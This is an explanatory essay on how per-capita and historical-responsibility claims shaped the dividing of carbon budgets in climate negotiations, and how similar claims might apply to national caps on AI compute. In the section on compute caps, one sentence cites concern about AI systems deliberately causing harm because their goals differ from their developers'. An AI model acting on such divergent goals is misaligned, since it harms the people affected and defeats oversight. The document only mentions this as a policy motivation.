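# Per-capita and historical-responsibility claims, from climate negotiations to limits on AI compute

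## What do these equity metrics measure, and what is a compute cap?

Per-capita and historical-responsibility claims are arguments about how countries should divide a shared limit. A government making a per-capita claim measures use per person, so a populous country may use more in total than a small one. A government appealing to historical responsibility adds up what each country has used over time and argues that the heaviest past users should now carry more of the burden. China, India, Brazil and other developing countries have made both claims in climate negotiations. Some researchers and policymakers have since begun to discuss limits on the computing power used for artificial intelligence. If such a limit ever applied to whole countries, governments would have to decide each country's share.

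In the climate case, the limit comes from physics. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg, van Soest and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finding that long-term warming rises almost linearly with the total amount emitted. Any temperature target therefore implies a fixed total of future emissions, which climate scientists call a carbon budget. Each country's emissions leave less of that budget for the others.

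### Two countries and one budget

Arland and Besia are two invented countries. Arland has 100 million people and industrialised early. Besia has 400 million and began to industrialise thirty years ago. Arland has emitted 80 units of carbon dioxide in its history and Besia 20. Today Arland emits 1.2 units a year and Besia 0.8. They have agreed on a temperature target that limits their combined future emissions to 100 units.

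Arland's negotiator might propose grandfathering, in which each country keeps its current share of the total, so Arland gets 60 units and Besia 40. Besia's negotiator replies that Arland has a fifth of the people but is asking for three-fifths of the budget, and proposes equal per-capita shares, which give Arland 20 units and Besia 80. A colleague from Besia's finance ministry thinks this is still too generous to Arland, because it ignores the 80 units Arland has already emitted. She would add past and future emissions together, divide the total of 200 units by population, and subtract what each country has already emitted. Arland's share is then 40 units and it has emitted 80, so it is 40 units in debt before the agreement starts. Besia's share is 160 units and it has emitted 20, so it may emit 140 more.

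Each rule can be written as a one-line formula. Let *b* be one country's share of the remaining budget *B*. Let *e* be the country's current yearly emissions, *p* its population and *h* its past emissions since an agreed start year. *E*, *P* and *H* are the same quantities summed over all countries.

| Rule | Formula | Arland | Besia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | *b* = (*e* / *E*) × *B* | 60 | 40 |
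| Equal per-capita share | *b* = (*p* / *P*) × *B* | 20 | 80 |
| Cumulative per-capita entitlement | *b* = (*p* / *P*) × (*B* + *H*) − *h* | −40 | 140 |

(These are simplified. Van den Berg and colleagues let populations change from year to year, and they can also discount old emissions. With constant populations and no discount, their equations reduce to the ones above.)

Arland's negative share follows directly from the third rule. Arland would have to stop emitting at once and either pay Besia for 40 units of its allowance or remove 40 units of carbon dioxide from the air. Besia's 140 units exceed the whole remaining budget, and they fit within it only if Arland repays its 40.

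Each formula rests on a view about what makes a claim legitimate. Van den Berg and colleagues class grandfathering under "acquired rights", the view that long use creates an entitlement, as it sometimes does with land or water. Equal per-capita shares rest on the view that people have equal worth, and so equal claims to a good that nobody made. The cumulative rule extends that premise to the past, since it is hard to see why equal claims to the atmosphere should begin on the day a treaty is signed.

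The choice of start year, though, can greatly change the result. Suppose Arland concedes that past emissions count, but only those of the last thirty years, on the ground that nobody knew better before then. Of its 80 units, 30 fall in that window, while all of Besia's 20 do. The pot shrinks to 150 units, and Arland's fifth is 30, which it has already used. It therefore has no debt but gets nothing more, and Besia gets the remaining 100.

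Real disputes are similar. Van den Berg and colleagues asked experts among their own co-authors which start year to use. Of nine answers, four were for 1850 (the industrial revolution), two for 1970 (when research on warming picked up) and three for 1990 (the first report of the UN's climate science panel). They also asked how steeply to discount old emissions. Two reasons to discount them are that part of the old carbon has left the atmosphere, and that emitting a tonne of carbon now produces more steel and cement than it once did, which gives countries that industrialise later an advantage. The most popular answer was 2 per cent a year, which makes a tonne emitted fifty years ago count for a little over a third of a tonne emitted now.

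When the researchers applied the rules to countries, using a world budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2011 to 2100, the cumulative rule gave the United States and Russia negative budgets and the European Union and Japan roughly zero. India did well under that rule and got its smallest budget under grandfathering. Moving the start year from 1850 to 1990 reduced the budgets of China and India by about 60 billion tonnes each. These figures don't establish what any country owes, and van den Berg and colleagues warn against treating them as targets, but they do show how much a country's budget depends on which rule a government picks.

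One compromise is a weighted average of grandfathering and equal per-capita shares. With equal weights, Arland gets 40 units and Besia gets 60. Seven of the nine experts chose equal weights, and one of them called this an "ignorant uniform prior", acknowledging that no principle singles out the midpoint.

### What the climate convention settled

Governments have fought over these rules under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which is dated May 1992 (United Nations, 1992) and has been in force since March 1994. In the preamble, the parties noted that the largest share of historical and current emissions had originated in developed countries and that emissions per head in developing countries were still relatively low. The preamble thus gives some support to both arguments made by Besia's officials.

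In Article 3, the parties agreed to protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and that developed countries should take the lead. *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (Weber, Brunner and Knutti, 2026) gives the usual reading of this principle, that everyone should contribute, and those who have emitted more in the past and have more money and technology should contribute more.

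The convention applies the principle by dividing countries into two groups. According to the UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers* page, Annex I covers the industrialised countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, in 1992, together with Russia, the Baltic states and several other Central and Eastern European countries that were then moving to market economies. The remaining parties, known as non-Annex I countries, are mostly developing countries, including China, India and Brazil. Annex I countries took on specific commitments to limit their emissions. The richer ones also promised money and help with technology, and the parties wrote into the convention that how far developing countries carry out their own commitments will depend on whether that help arrives.

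The parties wrote no formula into the United Nations text, which gives no start year and no weight for population. Weber and colleagues note that the Paris Agreement of 2015, which reused the 1992 phrase, also defines no metric for dividing anything. Governments that wanted a metric had to propose their own. In 1997 Brazil proposed setting targets by each country's past contribution to warming, according to UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal by Brazil*.

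The principle at least counts against grandfathering, which Weber and colleagues describe as ethically problematic to its critics and inconsistent with the convention's ideas of equity. Yet countries can easily adopt grandfathering without anyone defending it. If every country cuts its emissions by the same percentage, or freezes them at current levels, each keeps its present share of the total, and Arland gets what it asked for.

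### Compute, and why anyone would limit it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In training, the developer builds a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting it until it performs well. In inference, the finished model answers users. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

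Training a model takes far more compute than producing a single answer with it, but models produce a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that producing answers, known as inference, already took up the majority of all AI compute. They cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put inference at 90 per cent of that company's workload. The distinction matters for fair shares because a country that lacks the compute to train a frontier model has a different shortage from a country that lacks the compute to run such a model for its hospitals and schools.

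Models have become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers have used more compute to train them. Someone who worries about what very capable systems might do may therefore want to slow or cap the growth of training compute. Sastry and colleagues mention help with biological weapons, and systems that deliberately cause harm because their goals differ from ours. Compute is also much the easiest of the main technical inputs to control, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are information that people can easily copy and send anywhere.

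Sastry and colleagues, a group of academics, policy researchers and OpenAI staff, break this down into four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can refuse to provide them. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and work out how many operations per second they perform. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, the lithography machines that print the chips, and the factories.

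Governments have already used compute as a measure in this way. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did not cap compute, but a cap could use the same threshold.

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on compute for a training run, a data centre or a country. Only some caps would give each country a national allotment, meaning an amount of compute it may hold or use. Sastry and colleagues list caps among many possible mechanisms, along with slowing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI development among countries. They do not recommend the list as a whole, and they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

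They also acknowledge the weaknesses of compute as a measure. It is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little of it. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so a cap fixed in FLOP would become less strict each year unless somebody kept lowering it. Researchers call compute adjusted for these improvements "effective compute". A carbon budget doesn't have this last problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether an efficient or a wasteful factory emitted it.

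### Where things stand

No international compute cap is in force as of late November 2026, and recent news suggests that governments are not moving toward one. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times during the year, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on guardrails for AI safety, but mentions no limit on chips or training. Even the modest plan for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working a few days before the meeting, according to VOA's *US, nine partners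 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Existing restrictions on compute are unilateral. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chip supplies to data centres abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply any that give Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, roughly the equivalent of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States set this numerical limit on compute without negotiating shares or getting China's agreement, and does not apply it to itself.

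An agreed limit would be different. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace, the Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* pointed out that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race with the Americans still ahead. This is Arland's proposal in the invented example. The natural reply is Besia's, that a limit should take account of population or of what the leaders have already used. Could a country short of compute argue this way, as developing countries did about emissions, and would it persuade anyone?

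## How did per-capita emissions become an argument for lighter burdens?

The best-known early statement of Besia's argument is *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, by Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian pressure group. It came out in New Delhi in January 1991, when governments were about to negotiate the climate convention. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, had just ranked countries by how much each was adding to the greenhouse gases in the air, and had put Brazil third, China fourth and India fifth. Agarwal and Narain (1991) called the idea that India and China shared the blame "environmental colonialism".

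Some of their complaints were about data. WRI had used Brazil's forest loss in 1987, a freak year, as the average for the decade, which made its estimate several times too high. In their main calculation, though, they used WRI's emissions figures and changed only how WRI divided the Earth's natural capacity to absorb the gases.

### Sharing out the sinks

Oceans, forests and soils take up much of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and chemical reactions in the air remove most of the methane. Scientists call these sinks. By WRI's figures, people emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which sinks absorbed 17,500 million and 13,600 million stayed in the air. WRI calculated each country's share of total emissions and held it responsible for the same share of what stayed in the air. This method also divides the sinks in proportion to emissions, a form of grandfathering that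 gives the heaviest emitters the largest share. WRI in effect credited the United States with 2,519 million tonnes of absorption and India with only 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

Agarwal and Narain shared out the sinks by population instead. India had 16.2 per cent of the world's people, so it got 16.2 per cent of the 17,500 million tonnes, or about 2,800 million, but it emitted only about 1,050 million. The United States got about 830 million tonnes and emitted about 4,550 million. Agarwal and Narain then divided the unused allowances of India and other countries among the countries over their limit, again by population, and treated each country's remaining excess as its real contribution to warming. They did the same for methane, but counted CFCs (chemicals then common in refrigerators) in full because nothing in nature absorbs them.

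This method cut India's contribution from 230 million tonnes, measured as carbon, to 0.7 million, and China's from 380 million to 35 million. It raised the United States' contribution from 1,000 million to 1,532 million. They wrote that one American was equal to 8,150 Indians. The ratio is so high largely because the subtraction leaves India with almost nothing. Before the subtraction, the same data give a ratio of about 15 to 1 for carbon dioxide.

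Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so climate scientists would now reject Agarwal and Narain's assumption that the world can emit a certain amount each year without warming. They had used it to conclude that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate. Their ethical claim doesn't depend on this assumption, because negotiators can divide a finite budget by population as easily as a yearly allowance. A study for the Dutch government, which they cite with approval, had already divided a budget of 300 billion tonnes of carbon for the years to 2100 in this way. Its researchers found that, at 1986 rates, industrialised countries would use up their population share by 1999 and developing countries in 2169.

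Agarwal and Narain also argued that the purpose of emissions matters. They asked whether anyone could equate carbon dioxide from gas-guzzling cars with methane from the draught cattle and rice fields of subsistence farmers in West Bengal or Thailand, and they accused WRI of failing to separate the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. (Philosophers usually speak of subsistence emissions, after Henry Shue.) This argument differs from the case for equal shares, though people often conflate the two. If survival comes first, everyone is entitled to enough emissions for a decent life, but the rule for dividing the rest remains open, whereas equal shares divide all emissions, including those from luxuries.

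Their proposal went well beyond lighter burdens, giving each country tradeable quotas in proportion to its population. Together the quotas would add up to what the sinks absorb. Countries over their quota would buy unused quotas at $15 per tonne of carbon and pay a fine of $25 a tonne into a global fund on any remaining excess. The United States would have paid nearly $45 billion a year, and India would have received $8.3 billion, about half of what it then invested in electricity each year. Scholars argued over these conclusions in an international journal. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* excerpted replies, including one by Zhao Songqiao headed "Environmental colonialism: Term too strong".

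### Contraction and convergence

No American government would have agreed to pay $45 billion a year. The Global Commons Institute (GCI), a British campaign group, proposed reaching equal shares gradually.

The Global Commons Institute's *Contraction & convergence* (2007) describes a scheme in which negotiators first agree on a safe maximum concentration of greenhouse gases. Scientists then work out how much the world may emit in each future year, a total that shrinks over time (the contraction). Each country starts with roughly its present share of the yearly total. Its share then moves a little every year until, in an agreed convergence year, it equals the country's share of world population. Countries may sell any emission rights they don't use.

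The documentation of an interactive climate model, *Convergence formula*, gives the rule in its simplest form:

share next year = share this year + (population share − share this year) / years left until convergence

A country closes a tenth of the remaining gap with ten years to go, half with two years to go, and all of it in the last year. If populations are constant, the gap shrinks by the same amount each year.

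The example of Arland and Besia shows why the convergence date matters. Suppose they agree to cut their joint emissions in a straight line from 2 units a year to zero over a century, which uses exactly their budget of 100 units. Arland's share of the yearly total starts at 60 per cent and falls to 20 per cent, its share of the population.

| Convergence | Arland's total | Besia's total | Besia's highest yearly emissions |
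|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Year 20 | 27 | 73 | 1.3 |
| Year 50 | 37 | 63 | 0.9 |
| Year 100 | 47 | 53 | 0.8 |

If the convergence date moves from year 20 to year 50, Besia loses about 9 units of allowed emissions, more than eleven years' worth at its present rate. With convergence in year 100, Besia may never emit more than the 0.8 units a year it emits today, even though both governments have signed a treaty that promises equality. The calculation does not include Arland's 80 units of past emissions.

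A faster contraction also gives Arland a larger part of the budget. If the two countries reach zero in fifty years instead of a hundred, and leave the convergence date at year 50, the budget shrinks but Arland's part of it rises from 37 to 47 per cent, because more of the emissions occur while national shares are still close to today's. British supporters argued in *Political Support for C&C in the UK* that, for reasons of equity, a faster contraction should bring faster convergence.

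Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023), in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, describe an exponential version of the formula, also from GCI, with a parameter that shifts more of the change toward the end of the period. They also reconstruct "common but differentiated convergence", in which a poor country follows its own path until its emissions per head come near the world average (95 per cent of it, say) and only then begins to converge. Besia emits half the average per head, so it would be exempt at first. GCI's own charts used 2030 as the convergence date, while the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has used 2050 in the code of one of its models.

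### How India and China used the measure

Governments took up per-capita rights early. India's environment minister told the convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995, that "equal rights to carbon usage is fundamental to the convention", according to GCI's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"*. In August 1997 Zimbabwe's delegate asked for per-capita emissions rights on behalf of the African countries.

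GCI, which was campaigning for its own scheme, also counted China as an explicit supporter. The evidence is an October 1997 speech by Song Jian, the state councillor responsible for climate policy, but his words were less explicit than that. He said that many people in China, especially scientists, thought emissions standards should be per capita. He added that China had no duty to reduce its emissions and that no one had the right to stop families from using refrigerators. He named no convergence date and promised only to slow the growth of China's emissions.

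The measure gave these governments some leverage because the United States wanted emissions trading, and countries can't trade allowances until they have agreed who owns them. By GCI's account, on the last night of the Kyoto negotiations in December 1997, China and India said they would agree to trading only if there were "equitable allocations". The Africa Group said this was why it wanted contraction and convergence, and the Americans replied that it was too soon.

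India later promised that its emissions per head would not exceed those of developed countries. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh first said this on 8 June 2007 in Heiligendamm, Germany, at a summit of the G8, a group of large industrialised countries. India, then the world's fifth-largest emitter, had arrived under pressure from the European Union and the United States to make cuts (Bidwai 2007, *G8*). Singh repeated the promise to leaders in Hokkaido, Japan (Singh 2008, *Intervention by Prime Minister Dr Manmohan Singh at Major Economics Meeting*). In a later speech covered by The Hindu, he based the promise on a principle: "Every citizen of the globe has equal entitlement of the global atmospheric space."

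Singh's climate envoy, Shyam Saran, explained the thinking to Indian business leaders in April 2008. India emitted about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head and the United States more than 20. Saran argued that India had accepted a limit by taking the developed countries' average as its ceiling, and that the limit would fall as those countries cut their emissions. Pasricha, who covered a conference speech by Singh for Voice of America that February, concluded that a country so far below the ceiling was essentially refusing to cut anything, and both were right. WRI's president had calculated around 1990 that world emissions would rise by 68 per cent if China and India merely matched France's emissions per head. A ceiling at the rich countries' present level would therefore have done very little for the climate, and it could become useful only if those countries cut their own emissions.

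Saran also revived Agarwal and Narain's contrast under the names "lifestyle" and "survival" emissions. He asked whether a cap on India that might permanently deny electricity to 600 million people should be put on the same level as a speed limit on Germany's autobahns. He called the American demand for matching cuts from India and China the "NPT Approach", which he paraphrased as "I get to keep what I have because I got here first." The name refers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states keep their nuclear weapons and the other members give up the right to acquire any.

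Some official advisers in rich countries came to support equal shares. Adair Turner, who chaired the British government's climate committee, told members of parliament in February 2009 that any fair and workable deal he could imagine would end by mid-century with "roughly equal rights per capita to emit", as GCI's briefing *Contraction & Convergence* records. Australia's Garnaut review, excerpted in *C&C in Garnaut Report*, also found growing international support for the approach.

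### Objections and replies

The philosophical case for equal shares depends on a distinction that GCI draws between wealth that people create and wealth that they receive. Whoever built a factory can point to the work or risk that earned it, but no country can claim a larger part of the atmosphere on that ground. (Computer chips are on the factory's side of this line, and anyone who wants equal shares of compute will need some further argument.)

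Even someone who accepts this might worry that a rule that pays governments per head rewards population growth. The usual answer, which *Convergence formula* includes as an option, is to freeze the population figures in an agreed cut-off year. After that, a growing country has to divide a fixed share among more people. A cut-off isn't neutral either, and the Africa Group asked for the opposite, rights that "fully take into account the reality of population growth". In any case, the incentive looks tiny. By Agarwal and Narain's figures, each person's share of the sinks came to about 1.7 tonnes of carbon a year, worth $25 at their price. A government seems unlikely to change its population policy for that, though a much higher carbon price would make the worry more serious.

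Equal emissions allowances also don't give people equal living conditions. Canadians need heating, and a country with large rivers can produce clean electricity more cheaply than one without. Defenders of equal shares can reply that many cold countries are rich enough to buy allowances, and that heat creates needs too (Song Jian spoke of people living and working at 40 degrees). They can also reply that adding criteria encourages countries to argue for whichever ones favour them. GCI notes that coal-rich Australia favoured a formula based on emissions per unit of exports. These are good practical replies, but defenders who make them concede that tonnes are a countable but rough stand-in for what people should have equally. If the claim rests on people's equal worth, that is presumably warmth, light and a chance to prosper.

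A rich family in Delhi may emit as much as one in Paris, but India's low average shields it. Agarwal and Narain recognized this, and their remark about gas-guzzling cars included those "anywhere in the Third World", but Saran took his examples of lifestyle emissions only from Germany and the United States. His defenders could say that a treaty divides burdens among governments, and that India can still tax its own rich. A more thorough answer is the model Wittmann and Wolfsteiner describe, which estimates how emissions are spread within each country and caps what individuals may emit, so that the rich are counted wherever they live.

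Another objection is that poor countries' figures are too high because they include emissions from producing exports. Agarwal and Narain point out that Central American ranchers cleared forests to supply hamburger shops in the United States, yet the usual accounts assign the carbon to the exporting country. Statisticians could assign it to the consuming country instead. But the exporting country earns the income, and its government is the one that can regulate the ranches. Consumer-based figures also require tracing goods through world trade, which leaves much more room for dispute than adding up the fuel burned within each country.

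In *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009), the American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that equal per-capita permits are badly suited to helping poor people. Population is a weak measure of need, they say, and the permits go to governments, which may not pass the benefit on. They think giving money directly to the poor would do more good. They also doubt that the United States would ever agree to a scheme that cost it so much.

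Agarwal and Narain's own tables give this objection some support. China and India would have received about two-thirds of the payments to the top twenty sellers. That isn't damning, since the two countries held more than a third of the world's people, many of them very poor. Laos is a harder case. Because of deforestation it had among the highest net emissions per head in the world, and at $25 a tonne its fine would have come to almost $480 a person, against about $150 for each American. (They listed only industrialised and oil-rich countries as payers, so Laos escaped, but nothing in the per-capita rule exempts it.)

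Defenders of equal shares can reply that an entitlement isn't aid. Someone who farms a field he owns jointly with his neighbour owes the neighbour rent, whether or not the neighbour is poor, and he can't refuse to pay because a charity would spend the money better. Developing countries also had reason to distrust the alternative. Saran called the record on promised transfers of money and technology "dismal". Posner and Sunstein's argument works well against people who defend equal shares as a remedy for poverty, but much less well against people who think the atmosphere belongs to everyone equally. The second group still has to explain why the atmosphere should be shared equally when oil and farmland are not.

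Indian officials used both defences. In Hokkaido, Singh called the eradication of poverty the overriding priority of developing countries and also asked for an equitable sharing of "carbon space". Both defences support the same demand as long as a country is poor and emits little. Once a country grows rich, it can no longer cite poverty, and its emissions per head may also exceed an equal share. This happened to China, and its researchers turned to a version of the per-capita claim that also counts past emissions.

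## What did the Brazilian proposal measure, and why should past emissions count?

While India argued from emissions per head, Brazil tried to write past emissions into the Kyoto Protocol. In late May 1997, six months before the Kyoto conference, it submitted a draft protocol that would have divided a joint emissions cut among the industrialised countries according to how much each had already warmed the planet. The text is in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Berlin Mandate* (1997).

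The mandate in that title dates from 1995, when governments meeting in Berlin decided to negotiate emissions targets for Annex I countries but not for developing countries. Two years later the negotiators were discussing a cut of around 20 per cent, which an alliance of small island states had proposed. Some governments wanted every Annex I country to cut by the same percentage, which is a form of grandfathering. Brazil objected that a flat rate penalises countries that had kept their emissions low before the baseline year of 1990. Such countries have usually made the cheap cuts already, so each further tonne they cut costs more.

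### A joint target and a fund

Brazil proposed that the Annex I countries together hold their emissions at the 1990 level until 2000 and then reduce them steadily, to 30 per cent below that level in 2020. Officials would run a simple climate model twice, once with emissions constant at the 1990 level and once with the agreed reductions. The difference between the two results would be the amount of warming that Annex I had to avoid. Each country would take a share of this in proportion to its contribution to warming, including the effect of gases still in the air from its earlier emissions. Its ceiling would be the warming it would cause at constant emissions, minus its share of the avoided warming. A government could choose which gases to cut, and when, as long as it stayed under its ceiling. Brazil presented the resulting numbers as a starting point for bargaining, because the convention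 also recognises countries' special circumstances.

A country below its ceiling could sell the difference as credits to a country above its own. A country still over the limit would pay $3.33 into a "clean development fund" for every excess tonne-year, meaning one tonne of carbon in the air for one year. The $3.33 comes from a charge of $10 per excess tonne emitted. A country that emits one tonne too many in each of five years would owe $50, and those emissions build up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 tonne-years. Brazil thought $10 a tonne would be enough to get developing countries to take measures that were already worth taking. It was well below the $25 fine that Agarwal and Narain had suggested.

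Brazil's proposal set no targets for developing countries. They could apply to the fund for money, each up to a limit proportional to its own contribution to warming since 1990, so the biggest emitters among them could receive the most. Brazil argued that this would direct the money where it would do most to limit warming. That is sensible climate policy, but it seems inconsistent with the "polluter pays principle" under which Brazil introduced the fund, since Annex I countries faced larger bills for larger contributions to warming. At most a tenth of the fund could go to adaptation, so a low-lying island with tiny emissions would have received very little.

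### Why warming instead of yearly emissions?

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that this year's emissions are a poor guide to this year's harm and mainly indicate future harm. When a factory pollutes a river, by contrast, the waste soon washes away, so this year's discharge is a good guide to this year's harm. Brazil gave the example of the Kuwaiti oil wells that burned after the Gulf War, which briefly produced very high emissions but had a negligible effect on the climate. Miguez later stated the principle in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, a presentation for Brazil's science ministry: "Responsibility has to be associated with the effect of emissions".

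Brazil also considered emissions per person, per unit of economic output and per square kilometre. It rejected all three because every country would prefer the measure that made it look best, and because they relate to the causes of emissions rather than their effects. So Brazil and India, though allies in the negotiations, backed rival measures. Under Brazil's formula, two countries with the same emissions history would have owed the same amount, even if one had ten times as many people.

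The model behind the formula has two steps:

carbon in the air = sum, over all past years, of (emissions in that year × fraction still in the air)

warming = constant × sum, over all past years, of (extra carbon in the air in that year)

The fraction of an emission still in the air falls exponentially. Brazil assumed an average lifetime of 140 years for carbon dioxide, so about 80 per cent of a tonne remains after thirty years. For methane, with a lifetime of about twelve years, only 8 per cent remains. The second step rests on the idea that carbon in the air traps heat every year it stays there, and that the heat builds up. Miguez and Oliveira (2011), in *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime*, call this a "double accumulation". An old tonne therefore counts for more than a recent one because it has been trapping heat for longer, even though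 some of it has gone.

An invented case shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Two industrialised countries each emit one unit of carbon dioxide a year. The older emitter has done so for 100 years and the newer one for 20. They have agreed to cut their joint emissions by 30 per cent, which means removing 0.6 of their 2 units, and they divide the cut by responsibility. (Brazil would have set the targets in terms of warming. The table applies each share directly to yearly emissions, to keep the arithmetic short.)

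| Measure of responsibility | Older emitter : newer emitter | Older emitter's cut | Newer emitter's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's emissions | 50 : 50 | 30% | 30% |
| Cumulative emissions | 83 : 17 | 50% | 10% |
| Carbon still in the air | 79 : 21 | 48% | 12% |
| Warming, by Brazil's 1997 model | 95 : 5 | 57% | 3% |

Measured by cumulative emissions, the older emitter's share is 100 units and the newer emitter's is 20. Counting only the carbon still in the air lowers the older emitter's share a little, because a larger fraction of its carbon has had time to leave. The second accumulation shifts the shares much further the other way, so the newer emitter is required to do almost nothing.

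Brazil's figures for the real world followed the same pattern. In 1990, Annex I countries produced 75 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions, but they accounted for 79 per cent of the carbon that people had added to the air and 88 per cent of the warming. Brazil expected developing countries' yearly emissions to match those of Annex I by 2037, but their contribution to warming to catch up only in 2162. (The web version of the document from UNFCCC (1997) gives 2147.) These dates mattered because American politicians were stressing that developing countries would become the larger emitters. Miguez and Oliveira quote a US Senate resolution that put the date as early as 2015. Brazil answered that the date when developing countries' yearly emissions overtook those of Annex I would not show who had caused the warming.

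### What the reviewers found

The 88 per cent figure was too high. Brazil's second step assumes that the planet stores all the extra heat. But a warmer Earth radiates more heat into space, so the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide eventually levels off. The UNFCCC secretariat, reporting on an expert review in July 2001, noted that Brazil's assumption holds only for very short periods. In 1999 a Dutch team, den Elzen, Berk and colleagues, had called the original method "scientifically incorrect" in *The Brazilian Proposal and other Options for International Burden Sharing*. According to edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries' contribution to CO2 increases*, the team found that the method overstated the Annex I share of both the carbon in the air and the warming.

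The invented case shows roughly how large the error is. The older emitter's share of the warming would be 79 per cent if temperature followed the carbon in the air without delay, whereas Brazil's model puts it at 95 per cent. The right answer lies between the two, probably nearer to 79, since most other models, according to edie, show a response within a few years.

Brazil's estimates of past emissions were also unreliable. It had yearly figures for each country only from 1950, so for earlier years it fitted a growth curve to the country's emissions between 1950 and 1973 and extended it back to 1840. The faster a country's emissions grew after the war, the more recently they appeared to have begun, regardless of its actual earlier emissions. Where a state had broken up, as Czechoslovakia had, Brazil generally divided its past emissions among the successors in proportion to their emissions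 in 1990. Brazil described all these figures as illustrations, and the proposal could have worked with better ones.

Brazil revised the method and corrected the main error, but den Elzen and Metz (2001) found in *Scientific and methodological aspects of the Brazilian Proposal* that the new version still understated developing countries' contribution. Brazil and Britain then started a research group, MATCH, to do the calculation properly. It attracted more than 40 researchers from 14 countries, according to its *Summary report of the ad-hoc group for the modelling and assessment*.

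Better models could not settle everything, because many of the inputs are choices. *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2005) treats the period, the mix of gases and the indicator as policy choices. Each of these choices predictably favours some countries over others.

The start year is the most obvious of them. For Arland and Besia, counting only the last twenty years brings the older and newer emitters back to 50:50. *Differentiating future commitments on the basis of countries* (2005) reports the same tendency in a global model, where counting emissions only from 1990 spreads the cuts more evenly across regions. Governments that prefer a late start also have a technical argument, because the experts who met in Bonn in 2001 judged the data reliable from 1990 onwards and much more uncertain before.

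Adding more gases and sources raises the developing countries' share. In *Assessment of major uncertainties in calculating regional contributions to climate change*, den Elzen and Schaeffer (2000) calculated when developing countries' contribution to warming would equal that of industrialised countries. The date was 2065 when they counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2055 when they added carbon dioxide from clearing forests and other changes in land use, and 2030 when they also added methane and nitrous oxide. Even the latest date is almost a century earlier than Brazil's 2162, though den Elzen and Schaeffer also used a different forecast of future emissions. Later estimates that include forestry and the other gases put the industrialised countries' contribution at around 60 per cent in the early 2000s.

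Brazil had an obvious interest in which emissions were counted. Its draft protocol covered all three gases and in principle forests too, but its sample calculation counted only fossil fuels and cement. On that basis, Miguez and Oliveira put Brazil's share of warming up to 1990 at 0.32 per cent. WRI had ranked Brazil third in the world, but it included forest burning and overestimated it. Brazil's actual contribution presumably lies between these two estimates, and a government that presents its formula as objective can't keep selecting emission sources this way for long.

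The choice of indicator also affects how responsibility is divided. According to Den Elzen and Metz, yearly emissions favour Annex I countries, while cumulative emissions and carbon in the air favour developing countries. The speed of warming, which some governments wanted to add, counts against fast-growing countries. The temperature reached so far understates the responsibility of a country that has just begun to burn a lot of coal, because the climate takes time to respond and recent emissions have not yet had their full effect.

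Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation it can absorb. Anyone calculating countries' contributions to warming therefore has to decide whether to count all tonnes equally or to count early ones for more, since they had a stronger effect when they were emitted. Den Elzen and Schaeffer found that counting early tonnes for more makes the Annex I contribution considerably higher during this century. The choice can't be made on physics alone, since the early emitters' tonnes had a stronger effect only because they came first.

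Some uncertainties don't affect countries' shares of the warming. Scientists in the 1990s thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. If the planet is twice as sensitive as assumed, every country's contribution doubles and the shares stay the same.

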